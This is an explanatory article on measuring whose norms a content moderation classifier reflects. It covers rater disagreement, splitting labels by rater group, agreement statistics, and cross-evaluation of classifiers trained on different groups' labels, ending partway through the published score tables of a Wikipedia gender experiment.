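# Measuring whose norms a content moderation model reflects by comparing classifiers trained on different rater groups

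## How a moderation model takes its standards from the people who label its data

Content moderation is deciding which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. Large platforms receive far more text than people could read, so they use classifiers for much of this work. These are programs that sort each comment into categories such as toxic and non-toxic. To build one, developers usually collect comments, pay raters (called annotators in many papers) to label them, and fit a statistical model that predicts the labels from the text.

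Raters disagree about what counts as toxic or hateful, and no outside fact settles who is right. A classifier trained on their labels will therefore tend to match some people's idea of acceptable speech more closely than other people's. To find out whose idea it matches, researchers divide the labels among rater groups, which are sets of raters who share a trait, an attitude or a pattern of labelling. They train one classifier on each group's labels and then test every classifier on every group's labels. Interpreting the results requires knowing how a rating turns into a decision.

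### From a rating to a removal

Suppose a developer shows ten raters a comment from under a news story, "Only an idiot would believe this," and asks how toxic it is. Their answers will depend partly on how the question is worded. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) used Wikipedia comments whose raters chose among five answers, from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". The question described a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the rater leave a discussion. Given that question, six of the ten raters might pick one of the two toxic answers and four might pick "neither".

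Most classifiers need a single label per comment, so the developer has to combine the ten ratings. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text and found that 48 settle disagreement by simple majority, 27 by bringing in extra raters and eight by holding meetings. Nine discard the disputed comments, and a few use a different voting threshold. The invented comment, which six of the ten raters called toxic, is toxic under a simple majority but not under a two-thirds threshold. It would also lose its majority if the developer happened to replace two of the six with more tolerant people, because only four raters would then call it toxic. Outsiders often can't check for this, because 78 of the 135 datasets come with no information on the raters' demographics.

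Training then spreads the label to other comments. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, every word *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the toxicity score of a comment is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *b* + *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + …

where *xᵢ* is the number of times word *i* occurs and *b* is a constant. A common training procedure goes through the labelled comments and corrects each weight by *η*(*y* − *p*)*xᵢ*, where *y* is 1 for a toxic label and 0 for a non-toxic one, and *η* is a small step size. If the invented comment currently scores 0.5, a toxic label raises the weight of "idiot" by half a step and a non-toxic label lowers it by half a step. One comment hardly matters. But if a group of raters regularly lets mild insults pass, the same correction recurs across thousands of comments, and the finished weights apply that tolerance to comments no rater ever saw. Neural networks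 have no single weight per word, though developers fit them to labels by the same sort of repeated correction.

Finally, the platform picks a threshold and removes, hides or sends for review anything that scores above it. A low threshold makes any classifier strict, regardless of who labelled its data. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers on Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It found that researchers used ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 to decide what counted as toxic, often without reporting them. Jigsaw had normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real comment sections, so a score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of people would object to the comment.

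### Normative bias and two problems that resemble it

Binns and colleagues wrote of the "normative biases" of moderation systems. A model has a normative bias when it tends to reproduce one group's standard of acceptable speech better than another's. In their notation, a loss function *L* measures how far a classifier's predictions *Ŷ* are from a set of labels *Y*. Ordinary evaluation uses only one *Y*, but here each group supplies its own, and a model is biased towards group A over group B when *L*(*Ŷ*, *Y*_A) is smaller than *L*(*Ŷ*, *Y*_B).

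The definition is comparative and leaves open which group is right. Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral where people disagree about what is acceptable, and that no formula determines how far a fair classifier must reflect each viewpoint. The groups need not be ones that discrimination law protects. A platform may care more about whether its classifier follows liberal or conservative ideas of offence.

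Normative bias is different from unequal treatment of commenters. Hartmann and colleagues recount an example of unequal treatment, in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English. An auditor tests for unequal treatment by holding the standard fixed and comparing errors across comments by different people, and tests for normative bias by keeping the same comments and changing the labels.

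A model can also be unfair to the people a comment mentions. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Probably no sizeable group of raters would agree with that score, so a more likely cause is the choice of training comments, in which words for minorities appear mostly in attacks. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Sony PlayStation's classifiers, which were trained on previously moderated posts, had the same problem with friendly mentions of protected groups. The company reduced the false alarms by generating additional training examples that balanced toxic and benign mentions. Having new raters relabel the old posts would probably have helped much less.

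These problems can share a cause, which is partly why people confuse them. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that non-Black raters are more likely to label African-American English as toxic. A classifier that reproduces these raters' judgments will treat authors unequally because of its normative bias. The same unequal treatment could come from the raters' instructions or from the selection of text. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody outside the company can tell which cause applies to Perspective, because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were or how they worked.

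### Scoring classifiers and raters on ten comments

Comparing how well a model reproduces different standards requires a measure. The table lists ten invented comments, each with labels from three raters, the majority label, and a classifier's decision. A 1 means toxic and a 0 means non-toxic.

| Comment | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority label | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
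| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sensitivity is the share of comments labelled toxic that the classifier flags. The majority label marks four comments as toxic and the classifier flags two of them, so its sensitivity is 0.50. Specificity is the share of comments labelled non-toxic that the classifier does not flag. Here that is five of six, or 0.83.

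Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the label, is 0.70, but a program that never flags anything would get 0.60 on this table and 0.99 on a site where one comment in a hundred is toxic. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. The classifier gets 0.67 and the program that never flags gets 0.50, whatever the mix of comments.

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged comments that carry a toxic label (two of three here). It simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts toxic comments flagged, FP non-toxic comments flagged and FN toxic comments missed. In this example, F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. F1 is awkward for comparing groups because it depends on the share of comments a group labels toxic. If two comments in ten were toxic instead of four, F1 would fall to about 0.46 with the same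 sensitivity and specificity.

The same ten decisions have a sensitivity of 0.40 when scored against rater A's labels and 0.67 when scored against rater B's. The classifier is the same in both cases, and the sensitivity differs because A objects to more comments than B does.

Other statistics compare raters with each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

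Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own rate of toxic labels. A and B agree on eight of the ten comments, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. A labels 50% of the comments toxic and B labels 30% toxic, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a related statistic for more than two raters.

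Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement and takes any number of raters:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Three raters make three pairs of ratings per comment, or thirty pairs in all. Six of those pairs differ, two each on comments 3, 4 and 5, so the observed disagreement *D*ₒ is 0.20. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from all thirty differ. Of the thirty ratings, 11 are toxic and 19 are not, so *D*ₑ is 2 × (11/30) × (19/29), about 0.48. Alpha is then 0.58. Binns and colleagues chose alpha because it allows comments to have different numbers of ratings. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses it to divide moderation test questions into an agreed set and a disputed set, so that models can be scored differently on each.

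### Asking for a view and asking for a ruling

The meaning of a low kappa depends on what the developer asked the raters to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task. In own-view labelling, which they call descriptive, raters report what they find hateful. In rule-applying labelling, which they call prescriptive, raters apply a written standard instead of their own opinions.

To measure how much this changes, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition.

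| Task | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Written rule, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Written rule, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first row also shows why raw agreement is misleading. The kappa formula implies that raters in that group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance.

Detailed guidelines produced the agreement, since the instruction to apply criteria had almost no effect by itself. The control group disagreed about largely the same posts as the own-view group, which suggests that its members relied on their own opinions. This is one small experiment on one collection of posts, and high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because twenty people can share a misreading. But the gap between 0.20 and 0.78 is too large to be due to chance.

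If women and men label the same comments differently when asked for their own views, a difference in norms is a natural explanation. But their labels could also differ because some raters were inattentive or misunderstood unfamiliar slang, not because they applied a different standard. In July 2026 the digital-rights organisation EFF pointed to research that found inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets. The errors arose partly because companies had hired few raters who speak those languages.

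If all the raters were asked to apply the same rule, a difference between groups means instead that one group misapplied the rule or that the rule left a gap the groups filled differently. The labels were meant to reflect the norms of whoever wrote the rule. A classifier trained on one group's labels then reflects how that group interprets the rule, whether or not its members agree with it.

Many datasets fall between the two. The Wikipedia question gave raters a one-line description of toxicity, then asked them to judge by how they would probably react. Judging by the control group, such labels are probably closer to personal views than to rulings.

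### Moderation in 2026

Bernard writes that platforms have used machine-learning classifiers since around 2016, and by July 2026 EFF was calling automated moderation "the new norm". The newer tool is the large language model, a general-purpose text model that can take a written policy in its prompt and judge whether a comment breaks it. *Case as Judge* (2026) explains that this lets a platform change its rules without building a new training set, but that small changes in a policy's wording can also reverse decisions on the same content. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective, the best-known of the older services, and cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

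Meta illustrates how quickly content moderation is shifting to AI. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which drew on Axios. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported a year-end target of more than 90% for certain formats.

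*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the change had been a "mess" and that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. It also includes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more real violations. To count mistakes, Meta needs a set of answers it treats as correct, and in its March announcement it assigned human experts to evaluate the systems.

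A written policy takes some power away from the raters, but not all of it. Hartmann and colleagues observe that when a model takes its definition of harm from a prompt, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition. But written rules don't cover every case, and *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also takes deliberation, appeals and a reading of what a community values. Where the rules don't settle a case, a model has to rely on what it learned in training.

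Some of that training depends on raters' judgements. Bernard describes COPE, a moderation model trained on different content policies and the outcome each policy gives for a set of examples. Those outcomes reflect somebody's reading of the policy. The link to raters is less obvious for general-purpose models. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter toxic text out of their language models' training data. The judgements of Perspective's undocumented raters therefore helped determine what those models learned from.

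Raters also supply the labels used to test a model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels samples of posts from a written policy. Pinterest uses those labels only to estimate how much violating content people see, and leaves enforcement to separate models. Before a new measurement goes live, the language model's labels must agree closely enough with those of policy specialists and with the majority vote of three human reviews. A lenient model will therefore fail this check if the specialists and reviewers read the policy strictly.

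In the public benchmark from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), one person's judgment determined 293 of the labels. Two raters applied written guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky and disagreed on 314 of them, mostly over rude, intolerant or threatening content. They settled 21 of these by discussion, and the benchmark treats a third rater's decision as the correct answer for the rest.

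## Splitting the labels by rater group

Before training the classifiers, researchers have to split one pool of ratings into a set of labels for each rater group. Each set covers the same comments but uses only that group's ratings. A careless split can produce differences between groups that have nothing to do with their norms.

### The splitting procedure

*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics* (Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh, 2020) sets out the procedure most clearly. It uses part of Wikipedia Detox, a public collection of comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Paid raters had marked whether each of the 115,864 comments in that part contained a personal attack. The same data contains 1,365,217 ratings, or about twelve per comment, according to *Investigating Annotator Bias with a Graph-Based Approach* (Wich, Al Kuwatly and Groh, 2020).

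The first step is to choose a variable that divides the raters. Al Kuwatly and colleagues tried gender, first language, age and education. Raters were unevenly distributed over the five age bands and seven education levels, so they merged the age bands into under 30 and over 30, and the education levels into high school or less and above high school. Merging makes the groups large enough to use, but it hides any difference between a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old. They also excluded the ratings of 1,863 of the 4,053 raters, because the dataset has no demographic information for them.

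Under the same-comments rule, researchers keep a comment only if every group rated it. Without this rule, if women happened to rate comments from a bitter editing dispute while men rated comments from a quiet page, the women's labels would contain more attacks even with identical standards. Al Kuwatly and colleagues also ran their experiments without the rule, to have more data, and got very similar results. This suggests their groups had received a similar mix of comments, but researchers can't assume the same for other datasets.

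Each group should then supply the same number of raters per comment. A majority vote of six people is usually more stable than a majority vote of three, so a group with more raters would have cleaner labels that are easier for a classifier to learn. Al Kuwatly and colleagues kept only comments with at least six raters from each group, and drew six at random from each. This excludes a lot of data, because a comment needs at least twelve raters of known background and the average comment has only about twelve ratings in total.

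| Grouping variable | Comments left | Share of the original 115,864 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 8,478 | 7.3% |
| Gender | 5,501 | 4.7% |
| Education | 3,968 | 3.4% |
| First language | 2,547 | 2.2% |

The surviving comments are also ones with unusually many ratings, and they may not resemble the rest.

For the Detox toxicity ratings, Binns and colleagues kept only comments rated by at least one man and one woman. For each comment, they then drew ten ratings per gender with replacement, so the same rating could come up more than once. This keeps far more comments than requiring ten separate ratings from each gender. But if only one woman rated a comment, all ten "female" ratings are copies of hers. Women made up 28.6% of the raters and men 55.6%, so the women's labels probably rest on fewer people.

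The researcher then combines each group's ratings of a comment into one label. Six raters can split three against three, so a majority vote needs a tie-breaking rule, which should be the same for every group. Ratings on a scale can be combined in more ways. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2021) collected five ratings per comment, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and compared the highest rating with the median. They chose the median because a single outlier often determined the highest rating.

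When ratings are on a scale, researchers must also choose a cut-off for "toxic", which can affect whether the groups' labels differ. Suppose six women rate a comment 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and six men rate it 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The medians are 1 and 0. With a cut-off of 1 ("slightly toxic"), the women's label is toxic and the men's is not. With a cut-off of 2 ("moderately toxic"), both labels are non-toxic. Kumar and colleagues counted individual ratings as toxic from "moderately toxic" upwards, while Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reused the same data in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* and counted anything above zero as toxic.

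The last step is to build mixed labels as a control. Al Kuwatly and colleagues drew three raters from each group for the same comments, again six in total. A classifier trained on these labels differs from the group-trained ones only in who rated the comments.

The control needs to be the same size as the groups. Otherwise, a group can look unusual merely because it is smaller than the control. Wich and colleagues instead used the votes of all 4,053 raters as their baseline, and every classifier scored higher on the baseline labels than on any single group's labels. They attributed this to the larger number of ratings behind each baseline label.

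Raters are drawn at random, so a single draw could give misleading results. Al Kuwatly and colleagues therefore drew new raters for each of the 20 classifiers they trained per group. Binns and colleagues made ten sets of labels from men, ten from women and ten from a balanced mix of both.

### Datasets that permit a split

Splitting labels by rater group requires each rater's individual ratings, but Wich and colleagues complain that most hate speech datasets contain only combined labels. Splitting by demographics also requires the raters' traits, but Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found that more than half don't report them. Age and gender are each reported in 33 datasets, language in 32, education in 18, and political leaning in three. Even some datasets that report traits probably can't be split, because a paper can describe its raters as a whole without publishing each person's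 traits next to their ratings.

Four datasets come up repeatedly in this research: Detox, the data of Kumar and colleagues, Measuring Hate Speech, and DICES. Measuring Hate Speech is a collection of social media posts, and *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) describes its public release. DICES is a set of chatbot conversations that raters judged for safety. The table gives the figures from *DICES Dataset* (2023) for DICES-350, the smaller part of DICES.

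| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Recorded traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Detox (personal attacks) | 115,864 comments | 4,053 | about 12 | Gender, age, education, first language |
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments | 17,280 | 5 | Gender, age, race, LGBTQ+ status, education, politics, religion, parenthood, attitudes and experiences |
| Measuring Hate Speech (public release) | 39,565 posts | 8,472 | about 3.5 | Eight traits, including gender, age, race, education, ideology and income |
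| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 | 123 | Gender, age, race |

The dataset of Kumar and colleagues has the most detailed information on raters, but each comment has only five ratings, so a comparison using equal numbers from two groups can include at most two raters from each. If raters were assigned to comments at random, about 60% of the comments would have at least two men and two women. Only about 18% would have at least two LGBTQ+ raters and two others, since 16% of the raters identified as LGBTQ+. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately sampled more heavily from the ranges of Perspective scores that had produced the most disagreement in a pilot. This makes differences between groups easier to find, but it overstates how often they would occur on a real platform.

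Most comments in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset have too few ratings to split equally between rater groups. The exception is a reference set of 70 comments, which have more than 200 ratings each according to *Rating the Raters* (2026). They have so many because each rater received six comments from the reference set and 20 others, as *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes. Seventy comments are too few to train a classifier, but they allow a precise comparison of how groups rate.

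Every rater in DICES-350 judged every conversation, so training each group's classifier on the same conversations discards no data. After removing the 19 raters whom the dataset's creators flagged as unreliable, 104 remain. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) also notes the dataset's balanced mix of raters. However, the raters were judging a chatbot's replies, and they may hold a chatbot to different standards than they hold people.

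### Grouping raters by their attitudes

Researchers often group raters by demographics, mainly because that information is available. They can instead ask raters about their views and group them by their answers. A later section covers whether people who share a trait such as gender also share a norm.

Kumar and colleagues collected both kinds of information, so the two can be compared. They estimated how each trait changes the odds that a rater calls a random comment toxic, holding the other traits constant. Raters who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of raters who considered it unimportant. If raters who considered religion unimportant flagged 20% of comments, those who considered it very important would flag about 32%. Raters who thought dealing with toxic posts was mainly the sender's job had 0.62 times the odds of those who thought it was up to bystanders.

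Neither gender nor whether a rater was conservative or liberal made a significant difference. So for these raters, some attitudes were a better basis for a split than two of the most obvious demographic choices. That doesn't hold for every demographic choice, because LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of other raters.

The odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for others, but Kumar and colleagues asked about those experiences after the labelling task. They acknowledge that the comments may have influenced the answers.

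Researchers can also combine traits. Zhang and Çöltekin predicted individual raters' labels in the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues and in Measuring Hate Speech. On the hate speech data, their best model used the raters' traits and reached an F1 of 0.73, while a model that learned a separate output for each rater and used no traits reached 0.61. Earlier research on the toxicity data had found no benefit from grouping raters by one trait at a time, and Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that combinations carry more information.

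That may be true, but a combination of eight or so traits can come close to identifying a single person, so some of the gain could come from the model learning individual raters' habits. Combining traits also produces tiny groups, which are hard to use when the split needs several raters per comment.

### Grouping raters by how they label

Clustering needs no information about the raters except their ratings. Wich and colleagues built a graph of the 4,053 Detox raters, linking any two who had rated at least one comment in common and weighting each link by how similarly the two had rated. They then applied the Louvain method, an algorithm that looks for clusters with heavier links inside them than between them.

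The researchers tried four ways to calculate the link weights: the plain agreement rate, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and a formula of their own. Kappa and alpha are undefined when two raters used only one label between them, which is common when a pair shares a single comment. Dropping those links reduced the graph from 1,560,078 links to 691,229. Their own formula avoids the problem by giving a pair that agreed on its only shared comment a weight of 0.6, and a pair that disagreed 0.2. As the number of shared comments grows, the weight moves towards 1 for pairs that always agree and towards 0 for pairs that always disagree.

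Wich and colleagues kept clusters with at least 250 members, because smaller ones had rated too few comments to train a classifier. They then kept only comments that every remaining cluster had rated. With alpha as the weight, this left four clusters and 22,426 comments. The table shows how well classifiers predicted each cluster's labels. Scores are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for other comments, relative to the baseline classifier's 85.27 on the baseline labels.

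| Cluster | Agreement within the cluster (alpha) | Cluster's own classifier | Best other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −6.44 | −6.64 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −9.17 | −10.18 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −11.03 | −10.07 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −6.21 | −5.68 |

If the clusters had distinct standards, each cluster's own classifier should predict its labels best. This was true only of clusters 1 and 2, and by about a point at most. With the researchers' own formula, it was true of all three clusters, but never by more than 0.1 points. These figures seem to show only that some clusters' labels are harder to predict than others, whichever classifier is used, although Wich and colleagues consider the method suitable for identifying annotator bias. The raters in cluster 2 agree so little with one another that most of them may have been careless.

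Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, instead tried every division of the raters into two groups and kept the most polarised one. They scored each division with a polarization index, which compares agreement within each group with agreement among all raters on each comment, and averaged the index over all comments. Five raters can be divided in only 15 ways, but 30 can be divided in more than 500 million, so the method is practical only for small pools.

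They applied it to English tweets labelled for sexism and racism and to Italian tweets labelled for homophobia. For each dataset, they trained one classifier on the majority label from all raters and one on each group's majority label. An "inclusive" combination flagged a tweet if either group's classifier did. The F1 scores for the hateful class are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Everyone's labels | Group 1 | Group 2 | Inclusive |
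|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.778 |
| Racism | 0.312 | 0.488 | 0.419 | 0.542 |
| Homophobia | 0.273 | 0.355 | 0.262 | 0.367 |

At least one group's classifier beat the baseline on every dataset. But Akhtar and colleagues scored all the classifiers on the same fixed test labels, so we can't tell from the table whether each classifier fits its own group best. The racism scores are also unreliable, because the dataset has only 100 racist tweets and the researchers used a fifth of the dataset for testing.

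Group 1's classifier found 47% of the homophobic tweets, and 30% of its flags were correct. Group 2's classifier found only 18%, but 53% of its flags were correct. Group 1 seems to have been stricter than Group 2 about what counts as homophobic.

Both methods have a circularity problem. An algorithm that searches for raters who label alike will find some, even if their similarities are accidental. Clusters formed on one set of comments would be more convincing if their members also agreed on another set. Researchers would still have to work out what the members of a cluster have in common.

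### Checks before training

Training dozens of classifiers takes time, and simple statistics can show beforehand whether the groups rate differently. The easiest is the gap in average ratings. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) reports this gap for comments that both groups rated in the three Detox collections, which cover personal attacks, aggression and toxicity. The table gives the percentage that each group labelled positive, meaning attacking, aggressive or toxic.

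| Groups | Personal attack | Aggression | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 16.0 / 18.7 | 17.7 / 21.4 | 12.1 / 16.4 |
| Under 30 / over 30 | 15.8 / 18.5 | 17.8 / 20.9 | 12.5 / 15.1 |
| No bachelor's degree / bachelor's or above | 17.6 / 15.8 | 20.3 / 17.6 | 15.2 / 12.6 |
| Native / non-native English speakers | 20.0 / 14.4 | 23.2 / 16.1 | 16.9 / 11.8 |

Each gap is in the same direction in all three collections, and the largest is between native and non-native speakers. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation, although the tasks are too similar for the collections to count as three independent confirmations.

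The gender figures conflict with those of Binns and colleagues, who also used the toxicity collection. They reported that women's scores averaged 0.043 lower than men's and concluded that women found the comments less toxic. The most likely explanation is that the scale runs from very toxic at the bottom to very healthy at the top. A lower average would then mean that women were stricter, which matches the rates of Liu and colleagues. It helps to look up the direction of the scale before making this check.

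Another check is to compare agreement within and between groups. Binns and colleagues found an alpha of 0.47 among women and 0.49 among men. Al Kuwatly and colleagues found 0.45 and 0.51 in the personal-attack ratings, and 0.48 when they mixed the two. If men and women had very different standards, the mixed group should disagree more than either group alone. But its alpha is the average of the other two, so raters apparently agreed with the other gender about as often as with their own. The results for language, age and education are similar. Alpha is a coarse measure, though, and one group could be slightly stricter without visibly changing it.

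A regression of ratings on several traits at once helps separate their effects when the traits overlap, for instance because older raters are more likely to have degrees. Liu and colleagues calculated each rater's sensitivity and specificity against the majority label, then ran an analysis of variance, a close relative of regression, on all four traits. Age had a significant effect on both measures in all three collections, but education had none in any of them, even though its gaps in the table are about as large as those for age. Without this check, a researcher might have trained classifiers on an education split and attributed to education an effect caused by something else. However, the majority label mostly reflects the larger group, so members of that group can look more accurate than they are.

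A regression can also test whether groups react differently to particular kinds of comment. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, analysed 44,813 ratings of posts about people of colour in Measuring Hate Speech. White raters gave very slightly higher scores on average. Differences in how white raters and raters of colour responded to the wording explained 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the text and the rater's race. Both effects were statistically significant, but the analysis treated all ratings as independent, although the same people and posts appear many times. This usually makes small effects look more certain than they are.

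## Training a classifier on each group's labels and testing it on all of them

Once every rater group has labeled the same comments, researchers can train a classifier on each group's labels and test it on all the groups' labels, a procedure called cross-evaluation.

### The score matrix

The researcher sets some comments aside for testing and trains a classifier, *H*_g, on group *g*'s labels for the rest. The classifier then sorts the test comments into toxic and non-toxic, and the researcher scores its decisions against group *h*'s labels for the same comments:

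*M*(*g*, *h*) = *S*(*H*_g(*C*), *Y*_h)

*C* is the set of test comments, *Y*_h is group *h*'s labels for them, and *S* is a score such as sensitivity or balanced accuracy. The scores for all pairs of groups form the score matrix, with training groups as rows and test groups as columns, so two groups give four scores.

Only the labels should differ between classifiers. If the women's classifier were a neural network and the men's a logistic regression, a difference between their scores could come from the type of model. The test comments must also be new to every classifier, because a classifier could otherwise do well on its own group's labels by having memorised them.

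A study is hard to interpret if it tests each classifier only on its own group's labels, which fills in only the diagonal of the matrix. For *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets for racism and sexism, and had paid amateurs label the same tweets. With the same set of text features, the classifier trained and tested on the activists' labels reached an F1 of 91.24 out of 100, and the one trained and tested on the amateurs' labels reached 86.39. Waseem concluded that systems trained on expert labels outperform those trained on amateur labels.

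But the activists' labels may have been easier to predict. The baseline scores, 77.77 on the activists' labels and 70.84 on the amateurs', match what a program would get by giving every tweet the most common label. Such a program would score about seven points higher on the activists' labels, which is more than the gap between the trained classifiers. Testing each classifier on the other group's labels as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

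Binns and colleagues describe two ways to fill in part of the matrix. A researcher can score a single classifier against several groups' labels, which gives one row. This suits an auditor who can't retrain the model. A researcher can also score several classifiers, each trained on a different group's labels, against one set of test labels, which gives one column.

The second variant is useful to a platform that knows little about the people who labelled its comments. The platform could take a public dataset, split the raters by their inferred politics, train a classifier on each group's labels, and see which classifier best matches the labels on its own comments. Akhtar and colleagues did something similar when they trained a classifier on each of their polarised groups and scored the classifiers on one fixed set of test labels.

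The method comes from an experiment by Binns and colleagues, who varied both the training labels and the test labels. They did so because a single row wouldn't have let them tell whether training on another group's labels would change the results, and a single column wouldn't have let them tell whether the best classifier fits that group in particular or would come first on any group's labels.

### The Wikipedia experiment

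Binns and colleagues used the toxicity ratings from Wikipedia Detox. The dataset has over 100,000 comments, according to its download page, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, and each comment has about ten raters. The researchers chose to group raters by gender mainly because it was easy to get balanced samples of men and women, and they did not intend to draw general conclusions about gender and offence.

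The download page refers readers to the project's paper, *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), for the method of data collection. *Ex Machina* describes the sister collection on personal attacks. Only 0.9% of 37,611 randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to train a classifier well. The project therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Scores on such data are thus based on a far more hostile mix of comments than ordinary discussion pages contain.

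The raters in that collection had to pass a ten-question test, and the project removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%. This excluded only about 2% of contributors. Still, a test with correct answers can remove people whose standards differ from the researchers', and so make groups look more alike. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) studied raters' identities in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* and kept ambiguous examples about the groups concerned out of their screening questions to avoid imposing a correct answer.

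Binns and colleagues used classifiers that were simple even for 2017. The classifiers counted up to 10,000 different words and pairs of adjacent words, and used TF-IDF to reduce the influence of those that occur in many comments. A logistic regression then gave each word or pair a weight.

To check this design, Binns and colleagues first trained a classifier on everyone's labels. It reached an AUC of 0.914, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. They compared this with 0.96 for the best classifier of Wulczyn and colleagues, but that figure is for personal attacks and comes from a small neural network that used sequences of characters. Logistic regression on words and majority labels, which is closer to what Binns and colleagues built, reached 0.946 on attacks. The simpler design therefore seems adequate, though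 it was probably not the best available.

They then trained a classifier on each of the 30 sets of labels described in the previous section, ten from women, ten from men and ten balanced. They tested every classifier on women's, men's and balanced labels for unseen comments.

The gaps between women's and men's ratings described in the previous section were small but unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for alpha don't overlap (0.457 to 0.478 among women and 0.484 to 0.503 among men), and the interval for the gap in average scores excludes zero. But that gap is only 0.043, about a twentieth of the distance between neighbouring answers if those are one point apart.

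### The published scores

The first table gives the average sensitivity of each kind of classifier, and the second gives its average specificity.

| Sensitivity | Women's labels | Men's labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women-trained | 0.427 | 0.467 | 0.453 |
| Men-trained | 0.420 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
| Balanced-trained | 0.452 | 0.498 | 0.546 |

| Specificity | Women's labels | Men's labels | Balanced labels |
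|---|---|---|---|
| Women-trained | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| Men-trained | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Balanced-trained | 0.968 | 0.970 | 0.953 |

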